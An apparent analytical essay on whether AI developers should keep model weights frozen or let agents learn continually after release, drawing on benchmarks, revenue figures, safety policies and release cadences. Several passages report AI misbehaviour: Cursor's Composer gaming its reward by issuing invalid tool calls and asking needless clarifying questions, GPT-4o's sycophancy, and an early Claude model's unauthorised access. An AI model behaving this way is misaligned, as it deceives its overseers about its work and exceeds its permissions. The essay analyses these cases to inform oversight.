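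Their argument also applies only where the system keeps receiving a score that people can trust, which matters a lot for chatbots and office agents. They mention click-through rates, revenue and how often users accept suggestions. These may measure a product's popularity well, but GPT-4o's flattery shows what can happen when a developer trains on users' approval. Nobody has a comparable running score for whether an agent is honest or would refuse to help with a crime. So under the paper's condition, the case for continual learning is much stronger for keeping an agent competent than for keeping it aligned.

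A better argument that fixed models get less safe with age is that attackers can spend months probing the same weights, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them. The developer can block the trick with a new filter or a new version, but only after finding out about it. A model that learned from attacks might adapt sooner, although attackers could also try to influence what it learned. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi themselves advise companies to keep a fallback policy ready in case a learning system behaves unexpectedly, and a tested checkpoint would be an obvious choice.

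### What freezing still secures

Fixed weights make it possible to measure how often a model does something. In AISI's test, 9 of 43 runs were bad, a rate of 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate is probably between 11% and 35%. That calculation makes sense because every run used the same model. If the model had learned from each run, AISI would have had one run from each of 43 slightly different models, and bad behavior in earlier runs might have carried over into later ones.

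Evidence from public use also accumulates. When METR (2026) reviewed Claude Opus 4.6, it based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Those weeks are evidence about the next month because the weights will be the same. They can't rule out a model that would misbehave only when a rare opportunity arose, but they make it less likely that the model has common faults.

Freezing also makes it easier to trace an incident to its cause. After finding the last of the four cases of unauthorised access, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. The last one dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A developer that has kept such a version can give it the same task again and vary the instructions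 to see what made the difference. If the weights had been changing every day, the developer would need the exact weights from the day of the incident. It would also have to work out whether the fault came from the original training, something the model learned later, or a combination of the two.

Frozen models can also be rolled back. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update quickly because it already knew how the earlier version behaved. Rollback works only for faults that somebody notices and that the earlier version doesn't share. If a model had been learning continuously for six months, its last thoroughly tested checkpoint might be six months old. Restoring that checkpoint would erase everything customers had taught the model since, so a company might hesitate much longer before doing it.

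## Do agents need to change their weights to transform the economy?

Giving up easy rollback and fixed, testable checkpoints makes commercial sense only if customers get something valuable in return. Patel thinks they would, because agents can't do most jobs without learning on the job. Amodei thinks long contexts and broad training may be enough without it. There is now some evidence on both claims, but the two men are measuring different things.

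### Three measures of economic change

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers and pays $200 a month for each of them to use an AI assistant. Each handler then settles 10% more claims. The AI company earns $240,000 a year, and the insurer's output rises by 10%. But the share of claims that the AI settles unaided is zero, because a person still handles every one.

Patel judges agents mainly by the work they can do unaided, because he asks whether an agent can replace an employee who has spent six months learning the job. Amodei points to revenue, which he expects to reach trillions of dollars with the existing approach. Others make claims that could be tested only by measuring output. Transformer quotes two of them, neither of which includes a number. Zvi Mowshowitz says language models stuck at roughly their current level, without continual learning, would still have "a transformational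 impact". Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects developers to get something indistinguishable from human learning just by scaling up existing systems.

Output is the best measure of whether the economy has changed, but the best way to test whether agents need to change their weights is to see what work they can do without human help. If agents with good notes can take over most jobs done on a computer, weight learning isn't necessary. If they only speed up the people who hold those jobs, Patel could still be right that it is necessary, even if AI companies earn a great deal.

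### Separating learning from ability

A model may do its tenth task well because it was always good at such tasks, so a high score isn't evidence that it learned anything from the first nine. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs every system twice, once letting it keep its experience from problem to problem and once wiping its memory after each problem. The difference between the two scores is the gain from experience.

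In one of their six tasks, an agent plays a data engineer on the first day of a new job. It has to answer 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it doesn't use. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

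To compare tasks, the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (*r*_memory − *r*_reset) / (*r*_max − *r*_reset)

Here *r* is the average reward and *r*_max is the highest average possible. An agent that needs 12 queries per question without memory has a reward of 0.2. If memory cuts the number to 6, the reward rises to 0.6. If *r*_max is 1, the agent has gained 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or 50%.

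None of the real systems did that well across the six tasks. The table gives the results for two models with different ways of keeping experience.

| Model | How it keeps experience | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarises as the history grows | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% |
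| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves relevant ones | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% |

So systems with written memory do learn, but usually less than systems that keep everything. (Mem0 is the exception, although the margins of error for GPT-5.4 are wide.) This could lend some support to Amodei's view, since the simplest method, a long context, did best. But the sequences have 12 to 120 problems. A model can keep most or all of that in its context, but not six months of work.

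The low scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how people would score. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, is still working on human comparisons for some tasks. The tested models are also getting old. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only the original 12 systems, with slightly revised figures in which Sonnet 4.6 with full history and Claude Code tied at 24.1%.

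More importantly, the benchmark hasn't yet tested any system that changes its weights. It shows that frozen agents leave a lot unlearned, but not whether agents that change their weights would learn it. Asawa believes in weight learning for the long run. But in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the transcript of a talk he gave in August, he says that he expects few current weight-learning methods to learn well enough in realistic tasks, and that there is a year or two of easy improvement left in context and notes.

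Some of the failures he describes would probably persist under a different learning method. One agent had to forecast sales of bed frames in New York. When told that its forecast was too high, it lowered the number. When told that the new number was too low, it went back to its original forecast instead of trying something in between. In another task, an agent ignored useful data because it believed the data came from a different study design, which didn't exist. Self-distillation, Patel's preferred remedy, would just make an agent remember these mistaken conclusions more permanently.

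Two other benchmarks test when memory helps. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences designed so that later tasks can reuse earlier work, such as part of a solution or a piece of evidence. The designed sequences revealed clear differences between memory designs, and the ordinary ones mostly didn't. This is partly a measurement problem, because an agent can't show that it learns if the earlier tasks contain nothing worth learning. But when reuse wasn't guaranteed, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents 100 related tasks in each of five fields and lets them save skills as they go. Agents that worked through the tasks in order generally did better than agents that met each task separately, but the size of the gain varied a lot with the model and the field.

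A real job probably falls between these designs. A claims handler sees the same policy wording every week, but also gets cases that look misleadingly similar to old ones.

### Practice at an obscure board game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) became a prominent piece of evidence for Patel's side in July. In the game, *Earthborne Rangers*, a player explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. It is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and almost everything happens through text on cards, so poor vision would explain little of a low score. Agents played the opening section 10 or 30 times, took notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their attempts would count.

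Over 30 attempts, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20. The agents didn't get better at basics such as limiting "fatigue", which removes cards from a player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play takes 3.5 and gets about 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got fewer than 8. They also kept choosing similar decks, even though four-fifths of their attempts didn't count and they could have used those to try others.

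Epoch AI then gave the agents tactical and strategic advice from an experienced player, but they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. This resembles Patel's saxophone example, in which good instructions aren't enough to make someone a musician. However, a later guide with specific step-by-step instructions helped more, so at least part of the problem was the quality of the notes.

The headline result was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's current page, describes a measure much like Asawa's gain. An agent plays eight practice games and then two that count, and its score is the better of those two. The gain from practice is that score minus the score from a second run without the practice games. At the time of an outside audit in July, the gain was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one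 version of the test, and other frontier models gained two or three. They all used notes and summaries, with their weights fixed.

Total scores have risen faster. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI has since banned the card, although its best human player had used it too. Frontier models now average above the median of the 13 people who completed the human trial, and occasionally match the best of them. But a model can beat a person on the final score by starting higher, so this comparison doesn't show who learned more. Epoch AI can't wipe a person's memory for a second run, so it compares people's last two games with their first two. This may overstate how much they learned, because they knew the early games didn't count.

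Epoch AI stopped running 18-game versions because they cost much more and the extra games had little effect. That small effect still favours Patel. If an agent has learned most of what it will learn after eight practice games, it isn't much like an employee who is still improving in month six. The auditors, Generality Labs, partly blamed the set-up, having seen agents fill their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and leave contradictions uncorrected. Epoch AI reasonably declined to force agents to tidy their notes, because keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure.

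Within a session, frontier models can already learn quickly. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar interactive games and counts how many actions it needs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports a nearly perfect score with a custom adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one call to the next. Preserving that reasoning raised the score without any change to the weights. These results count against the idea that models with poor sample efficiency in training must also learn inefficiently in use. But the games are short, and a few good guesses about the rules help a lot.

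### Office work with the weights fixed

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closest to testing a whole job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent works for a team that makes computer chips from an old open-source design. It first finds out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, gets them through a security review, and writes a notice for customers who already own the chips. An agent that forgets or misjudges something early on will do worse later in the task.

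All the agents kept notes and skills from task to task while their weights stayed fixed. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.17% of the 600 levels with one submission per level. When it got some feedback and a second try after a failed submission, it passed 47.67%. It finished all five levels in only 28 of the 120 tasks.

These figures understate how well the agents performed. An agent that fails level 2 is also marked as failing levels 3, 4 and 5, which it never attempts. With a second try allowed, Opus 5 reached 378 levels and passed 286, or 76%. It passed 86% of the first levels and, at each later stage, between 66% and 85% of the levels it reached. Its pass rate didn't decline steadily, though the tasks it got further into may have been easier. The marking is also strict. A level has about 27 requirements on average and the agent has to meet every one, so an agent with an independent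 98% chance on each would pass only 58% of the time. A manager would often accept work that narrowly failed after a small correction, but it wouldn't count as unaided.

The exam also can't show how much the agents learned. In the second run, they get feedback and repeat the same work, and anyone might do better on a second attempt. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that a fair comparison would wipe the agent's memory before each task and hold everything else fixed.

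It does show how much the software around a frozen model matters. Six models took the exam in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With a second try allowed, they averaged 28.17% in one and 16.75% in the other. A company disappointed with its agents may therefore be able to improve them for less money by changing this software instead of the weights.

The exam didn't include the newest models, but other benchmarks do. These are the top scores that Snorkel AI listed in late November for several kinds of work:

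| Benchmark | Kind of work | Top model listed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Software engineering through a command line | Copilot Fusion | 71.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | Long professional tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 47.5% |
| SnorkelLegal | Legal work | Gemini 4 Argon | 46.0% |
| SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | Insurance decisions from incomplete evidence | Grok 4.7 | 30.5% |
| WorkplaceAgents | Professional documents and other deliverables | Gemini 4 Argon | 21.2% |
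| SWE-bench CLI | Code changes across several files | Opus 5.5 | 16.6% |
| MBABench 2.0 | Financial models in spreadsheets | GPT-6 Astra | 15.8% |

One of the two lowest scores is for software and the other is for office work, so the results don't show the gap in favor of software that would support Patel's argument. Scores on different benchmarks aren't really comparable, because the designers choose how hard to make the tasks. But the scores do show that agents with fixed weights fail at a large share of difficult professional work when nobody helps them.

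Agents may fail these benchmarks for reasons other than fixed weights. Most of the benchmarks treat each task as a separate problem, so they are more like a new employee's first day than their sixth month. If an agent builds a bad financial model from files that contain everything it needs, it lacks skill or care, and the next version might well fix that. Updating the weights would be the obvious remedy only for mistakes an agent makes because it lacks knowledge it could have picked up on the job but couldn't have written down.

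### What companies already get from frozen models

AI companies' own figures are more impressive. According to Infobae's report on Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers still direct and review much of this work, so Claude's role is closer to that of the insurer's assistant than to that of an agent working alone. But the company's engineers now rarely type code, and that change doesn't seem to have required a breakthrough in weight learning.

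OpenAI has published a figure closer to Patel's measure. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI released several new models in between, so the rate doubled in seven months while the company was still freezing models and replacing them. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over and probably keep the ones they expect an agent to get wrong, so the share of a researcher's whole job that agents can complete is lower than 46%.

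Agents also succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code that serves models to users (25%). Patel might suspect that serving code depends on unwritten knowledge of OpenAI's systems. But it may just be harder to write, because it has to be fast as well as correct, while an agent monitoring a training run can check charts against a rule. OpenAI could test this by giving agents the notes of an engineer who has worked on the serving code for years. If success stayed near 25%, missing information wouldn't be the main problem.

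The best evidence for frozen models is their revenue. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, more than the $90 billion expert forecasters had expected by the end of the year. Customers evidently find these products useful even though the models don't learn by updating their weights. But $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world economy, and some of it pays for assistants that make employees faster without replacing any. This revenue supports Amodei's claim that frozen models are a very good business. It would have to grow at least tenfold to reach the trillions he expects, and even that might not answer Patel's question about whole jobs.

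The figures on Anthropic and OpenAI's own work also come from a favourable case, since software and AI research are mostly written down. The figures are a better guide to other work recorded mostly in documents than to work on a hospital ward or in a sales team.

### Computer use as a test of Patel's claim

Patel argues that computer use has lagged behind coding because agents can't practise on a real website thousands of times. Progress since then should help show whether he is right.

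OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 long tasks in ordinary computer programs. In Snorkel AI's late-November list, Claude Opus 5 led with 44.33%, using up to 500 steps. The best agents can probably score higher, because the list had only three results and didn't include the model that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as state of the art in computer use. Even 44% can require high reliability. If a task takes 100 steps and any one mistake ruins it, an agent has to get about 99.2% of its steps right to finish 44% of such tasks. But an agent that fails more than half its tasks is still far from one that someone could leave alone with the company's accounts.

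Patel would expect this kind of improvement now that developers buy copies of popular websites for agents to practise on. But the agents practise before release and their weights stay fixed afterwards, which is the approach his opponents recommend. Computer use may therefore support Patel's explanation of why models struggle and Amodei's view of what to do about it.

Lack of practice may not have been the main obstacle. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel mentions two other reasons for the slow start. Models see much less good visual material than text in pre-training, and screen recordings fill the context window quickly. Better vision and more efficient memory would help with both, and neither requires an agent to practice a task like Amazon's checkout a thousand times. Easy practice also doesn't guarantee success. Developers can copy a code repository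 as often as they like, yet the best agent scores only 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI.

A sharper test would compare familiar software with software that nobody has copied. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of tasks in Slack and 65% of similar tasks in a hospital's twenty-year-old booking system. Its practice would then have carried over to a program it had never seen, as the frozen-model camp expects. If it succeeds at only 20% of the booking tasks, Patel has a much better case, particularly if giving it a week of notes on the system's quirks doesn't help much. The hospital might then want a model that could practise on its system and keep the skill.

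Even this test would leave out the work he cares about most, such as winning elections, which nobody can copy at all. Progress in computer use is weak evidence about jobs like that.

### Results that would change each side's mind

The insurer from the beginning of this section could run a more direct test by hiring ten new claims handlers and starting ten agents on the same day. The agents would keep notes, but their weights wouldn't change, and the same supervisors would correct everyone's work. After six months, the people and agents would each decide the same 200 new claims, and reviewers would mark the decisions without knowing who made them. Ten more agents with empty notes would decide the same claims, to show what the model could do without experience of the job.

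If the agents with notes match the people and the agents without notes don't, Patel should change his mind about this job, because the agents with notes will have learned usefully for six months with no change to their weights. If both groups of agents match the people, the job never required much learning, which would also be a problem for his view. If neither group does, the result is less clear, because the model might lack an ability that changing its weights wouldn't supply either.

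To test Amodei's view, the insurer would need another ten agents whose weights learned from the same six months of work, perhaps by self-distillation. The results would cast doubt on his view if these agents did clearly better than the agents with notes, and if a newer frozen model couldn't close the gap after reading those notes. Few customers would probably accept a model that keeps changing for a lead of one claim in 200, but more might for a lead of 20, especially if it was still growing at the end.

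Researchers could start much more cheaply by running *Continual Learning Exam* again with the agents' memories wiped before each task, and then adding a system that updates its weights. But neither the exam nor the insurer's trial would settle the question for every occupation. Claims handling depends on policies and precedents that are mostly written down, so it suits an agent that keeps notes. A fair test of Patel's argument would also need to include work that people learn mainly by doing, such as telling macrophages from lookalikes.

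## How strong the commercial pull is, and how long freezing could last

No employer appears to have run a trial like the insurer's. The nearest thing is a commercial product, Cursor's coding agent. In March 2026 Cursor described how the agent learns from customers' reactions and published the gains.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

The agent, Composer, edits code and runs programs on a user's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a training environment can imitate a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer who directs the agent and reacts to what it does. Cursor therefore also trains on real sessions, in rounds:

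1. It collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. Software turns their reactions into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new checkpoint goes through automatic tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who let the product choose a model for them. Their sessions supply the data for the next round.

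Each round takes Cursor about five hours. It moves this quickly partly because its training method works best on attempts made with the current weights. Sessions from before an update show how a slightly different model behaved, and training on them is more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. Cursor therefore has to release each version to improve the next. A company that adopts this method has a technical reason to release often, even if it has no competitors.

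Cursor measured the results by giving different versions to different users. With Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. If those are relative changes and users had been keeping 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or state how many rounds the gains took, so it is hard to tell whether another month would bring gains as large.

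Composer also found two ways to raise its reward without doing its tasks better. It reads files and runs programs by issuing commands known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid losing reward for the failure. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad results.

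Composer's second trick was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. It learned this because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A single question wouldn't have looked wrong, since a good agent does ask when a request is ambiguous, but Cursor's monitoring showed that the rate of edits was dropping, so Cursor changed the reward.

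Jackson and colleagues think cheating is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but more likely to be caught, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate it. They compare each attempt to a bug report. That seems right for faults that users can see and object to. But Cursor caught the needless questions by watching a statistic, and someone has to choose which statistics to watch. A company that extended this training loop to legal work or nursing would need new rewards for each field and would have to find the loopholes in them.

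The loop is the clearest evidence that a company can make money by updating a model's weights after release, but unlike Patel's agent, which learns one person's job, it gives every user the same update. Programming also provides unusually quick feedback, typically within an hour of an edit. And customers would be pleased to keep two more edits in every hundred, but that improvement wouldn't make a frozen competitor look obsolete.

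### How much feedback one customer can give

Cursor had already tried live training on Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. Cursor could give it 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

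0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The model therefore learns when to keep quiet.

The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. So programmers got roughly the same amount of help with many fewer interruptions. That is an improvement, but the model was adjusting to one preference Cursor had defined in advance, and it had every user's reactions to learn from.

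Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would bring it closer to Patel's idea. A single organisation produces far less feedback, though. Suppose a customer wants to check that an update has raised the share of edits it keeps from 80% to 81.8%, about the size of Composer's gain. By a standard rule of thumb, it needs roughly 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² results from each version, where *p* is now the share kept and *d* is the difference:

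16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0182² ≈ 7,700

That makes 15,400 verdicts for the two versions. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, so that users check in every few hours or less often and give fewer but clearer verdicts. If each person judged three finished tasks a day, a company with 500 engineers would need about ten working days. A firm with 20 lawyers would need about a year, and its supplier would probably have replaced the underlying model several times by then.

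The law firm could detect a larger gain, such as a rise from 80% to 89%, in a couple of weeks, because a gain five times as big needs about a twenty-fifth of the data. Learning may also take less data than proving that it helped, especially with self-distillation, which needs no score. But a firm that pays extra for its own weights will want to know whether they are better, so weight learning for individual customers probably has to produce large gains before it sells.

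### The precedent of recommender systems

Companies that run recommender systems have already given up freezing. These systems choose the videos, products and advertisements that people see online, and their success depends on guessing what someone wants now. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender system built by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that keeps training after release.

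Suppose someone who normally watches football clicks on a baking video. The system logs the click and matches it with the information it had about the person and the video to create a new training example. One group of machines uses the example to update the weights, then sends the changed values to the machines that serve users. These transfers happen minutes apart and can't interrupt the service. ByteDance saves a full copy once a day, mainly in case a machine fails. It chose not to save copies more often because it found that losing a day of one machine's learning did little harm.

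Competition could plausibly push chatbots in the same direction, but ByteDance's reasons for the design don't apply to them very well. Liu and colleagues contrast a user's interests, which can shift from one minute to the next, with patterns in language, which they say barely change over centuries. That exaggerates how stable language-model work is, since a software library can change in a week. Still, the skill of drafting a contract doesn't become outdated within hours, and a law firm has little to gain from an update that is minutes old rather than weeks old.

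The fast-changing part of Monolith also isn't much like a language model's weights. Most of the system is an enormous table with separate entries for users, videos and other items, and the frequent transfers include only the entries that have changed. ByteDance updates the neural network's shared weights less often. A user's entry is more like ChatGPT's notes about that user than like a general skill, and a chatbot can rewrite its notes in seconds while its weights stay frozen.

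The precedent shows that companies will train a live model continuously when fresh information is worth money and clicks constantly measure success. Advertising, shopping and code completion meet both conditions. An agent that negotiates leases gets one result every few weeks, and even that may not show whether it negotiated well.

### Learning from customers through new versions

Cursor does not seem to have relied more and more on live learning in its later models, as it should have done if live learning gave a decisive advantage. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. In May, Cursor credited Composer 2.5's improvement to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods.

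Cursor then worked with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on larger models. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens showing how people and agents work with code. The companies trained the model on this data before releasing it as a numbered version. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes another numbered version, with a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours. Cursor mentioned no live updates for either model. It may still run the five-hour loop on Composer, but its most capable models followed the usual sequence of training, testing and release.

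Customers' work is evidently valuable in either case. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August (The Information, *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*), although it was also paying for a popular product and its staff. Cursor became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). SpaceX now has the loop, the customers and a frontier model, and so far it sells numbered versions.

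AI companies have a strong commercial reason to learn from customers, but whether they have one to do it without a release cycle depends on how far the delay sets them back. Suppose a month of live learning increases the number of the model's edits that users keep by 2%, and a competitor learns just as much from similar data but releases once a month. The competitor is level just after each release and falls 2% behind by the next, so it trails by 1% on average. If training and testing take another month, it trails by 3% on average. Few customers would change supplier for that. They might if a month of learning brought a 20% gain, or if the competitor learned much less from old sessions than from fresh ones.

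Giving models realistic practice before release is also starting to take less human labour. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel complained partly that copying real software takes too much labour. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified a problem and how to check the solution, and large groups of agents built and tested the practice environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. This method won't produce a replica of an election, but it leaves fewer ordinary office skills that a model can learn only from customers.

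The one report of a general-purpose chatbot learning from use every week is Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a shop's blog. It describes a "Rapid Learning Architecture" in the version that entered public testing in February 2026. The post is weak evidence that the feature worked as advertised. If it did, it wasn't enough to put the company ahead, since Musk told Cursor's staff in August that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind. The company caught up that month with Grok 4.6, a better model that it had trained before release. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an index of nine benchmarks, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Claude Fable 5. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) attributes the model's stronger foundation to a longer training run, better data and an improved recipe.

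### Whether restraint survives competition

Weight learning may become much more valuable than this, and developers would then have to decide whether to hold it back anyway. Anthropic's promise to pause gives some idea of how long such restraint lasts. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed in its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, in a new version of the policy that separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

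Anthropic explicitly gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

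Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons, one of which would complicate a promise to limit weight learning. The company had expected clear thresholds, but it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A rule that a model mustn't drift "too far" from its tested checkpoint would be at least as hard to apply.

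Parts of the policy worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and kept them, having found it could do so at reasonable cost. The commitments that lasted were ones a company could keep while still selling its best model.

Freezing currently belongs in that group. It costs a company much less than a pause would, so it will probably outlast the pledge. But no developer would have to break a promise to end it. Anthropic has promised programmers that changed weights will get a new model ID, and it could keep that promise while changing the weights every day. Written policies also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between February and 8 July.

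Companies could try to hold back together, but that carries a legal risk in the United States. Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued all four companies on 18 September. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim may well fail, since saying similar things in public isn't necessarily an agreement. A private deal not to sell agents that learn on the job would be much easier to challenge in court, because it would keep a better product from customers. A government could remove the legal risk by imposing the limit itself or by exempting safety talks from antitrust law, and Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption.

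Even a lawful agreement among the largest American developers would not cover companies that start from a downloadable model. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model with about a trillion weights. After further training, Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's own tests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes this performance as comparable to state-of-the-art systems. A company with enough users could therefore run a live training loop without training a frontier model from scratch.

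An open-weight company would still start from behind, because the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months. To overtake a frozen model, an open-weight agent would have to improve more by learning on the job than the leading developers' models improve through new versions in those months. Gains the size of Composer's would be far too small. An open-weight company is more likely to put enough pressure on developers to stop freezing their models if it competes in a narrow field such as coding, where it can specialise, than if it competes across all office work.

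### How far shorter release cycles could go

Freezing could also end gradually, as developers replace their models more often. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted the days between major releases at each of seven developers. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, up to mid-July. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same periods.

Anthropic's release dates reproduce the first two of its figures. In 2024 it released Claude 3 on 4 March, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June and an upgraded version on 22 October, with gaps of 108 and 124 days. In 2025 it made six releases between 24 February and 24 November, a span of 273 days, so they were 55 days apart on average. Excluding Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, raises the average to 68 days, but that still combines different product lines. A customer who used only Opus in 2025 got Opus 4 in May,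 4.1 in August and 4.5 in November, or a new version about every three months.

Even at face value, the trend has a long way to go before it reaches Cursor's pace. A gap of 29 days is 696 hours, and if it halves every year, the time needed to reach five hours is

log₂(696 / 5) ≈ 7.1 years

or some time in 2033. Slower rates push the date back considerably:

| Developer and assumption | Gap in 2026 | Years until daily releases | Years until every five hours |
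|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, halving each year | 29 days | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| OpenAI, average rate since 2024 | 35 days | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| OpenAI, rate from 2025 to 2026 | 35 days | 9.0 | 12.9 |

Segreto doubts that the halving will continue. Part of it came from developers switching from occasional flagship models to smaller, more frequent ones, and they can make that switch only once. Google's average gap widened in 2026. Customers may not want much faster releases either. At the current pace, Anthropic would release about three more models during the three months the bank spends checking one.

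Based on this calculation, shorter cycles alone are unlikely to end freezing soon. A sudden change is still possible, because Cursor reached a five-hour cycle by building a separate system that adjusts existing weights, not by gradually shortening a monthly schedule. Another developer could do the same whenever the gains seemed worth the trouble. AI that does more of the research and testing could also shorten the cycle faster than the past trend implies.

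### Comparing the forecasts

Forecasts of continual learning range from this year to the 2040s, mostly because people are predicting different things.

| Who | When | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns white-collar work as easily as a person | 2032 |
| A co-author of *AI 2027* | 2025 | Even odds of the same | End of 2028 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | About 2030 to 2035 |
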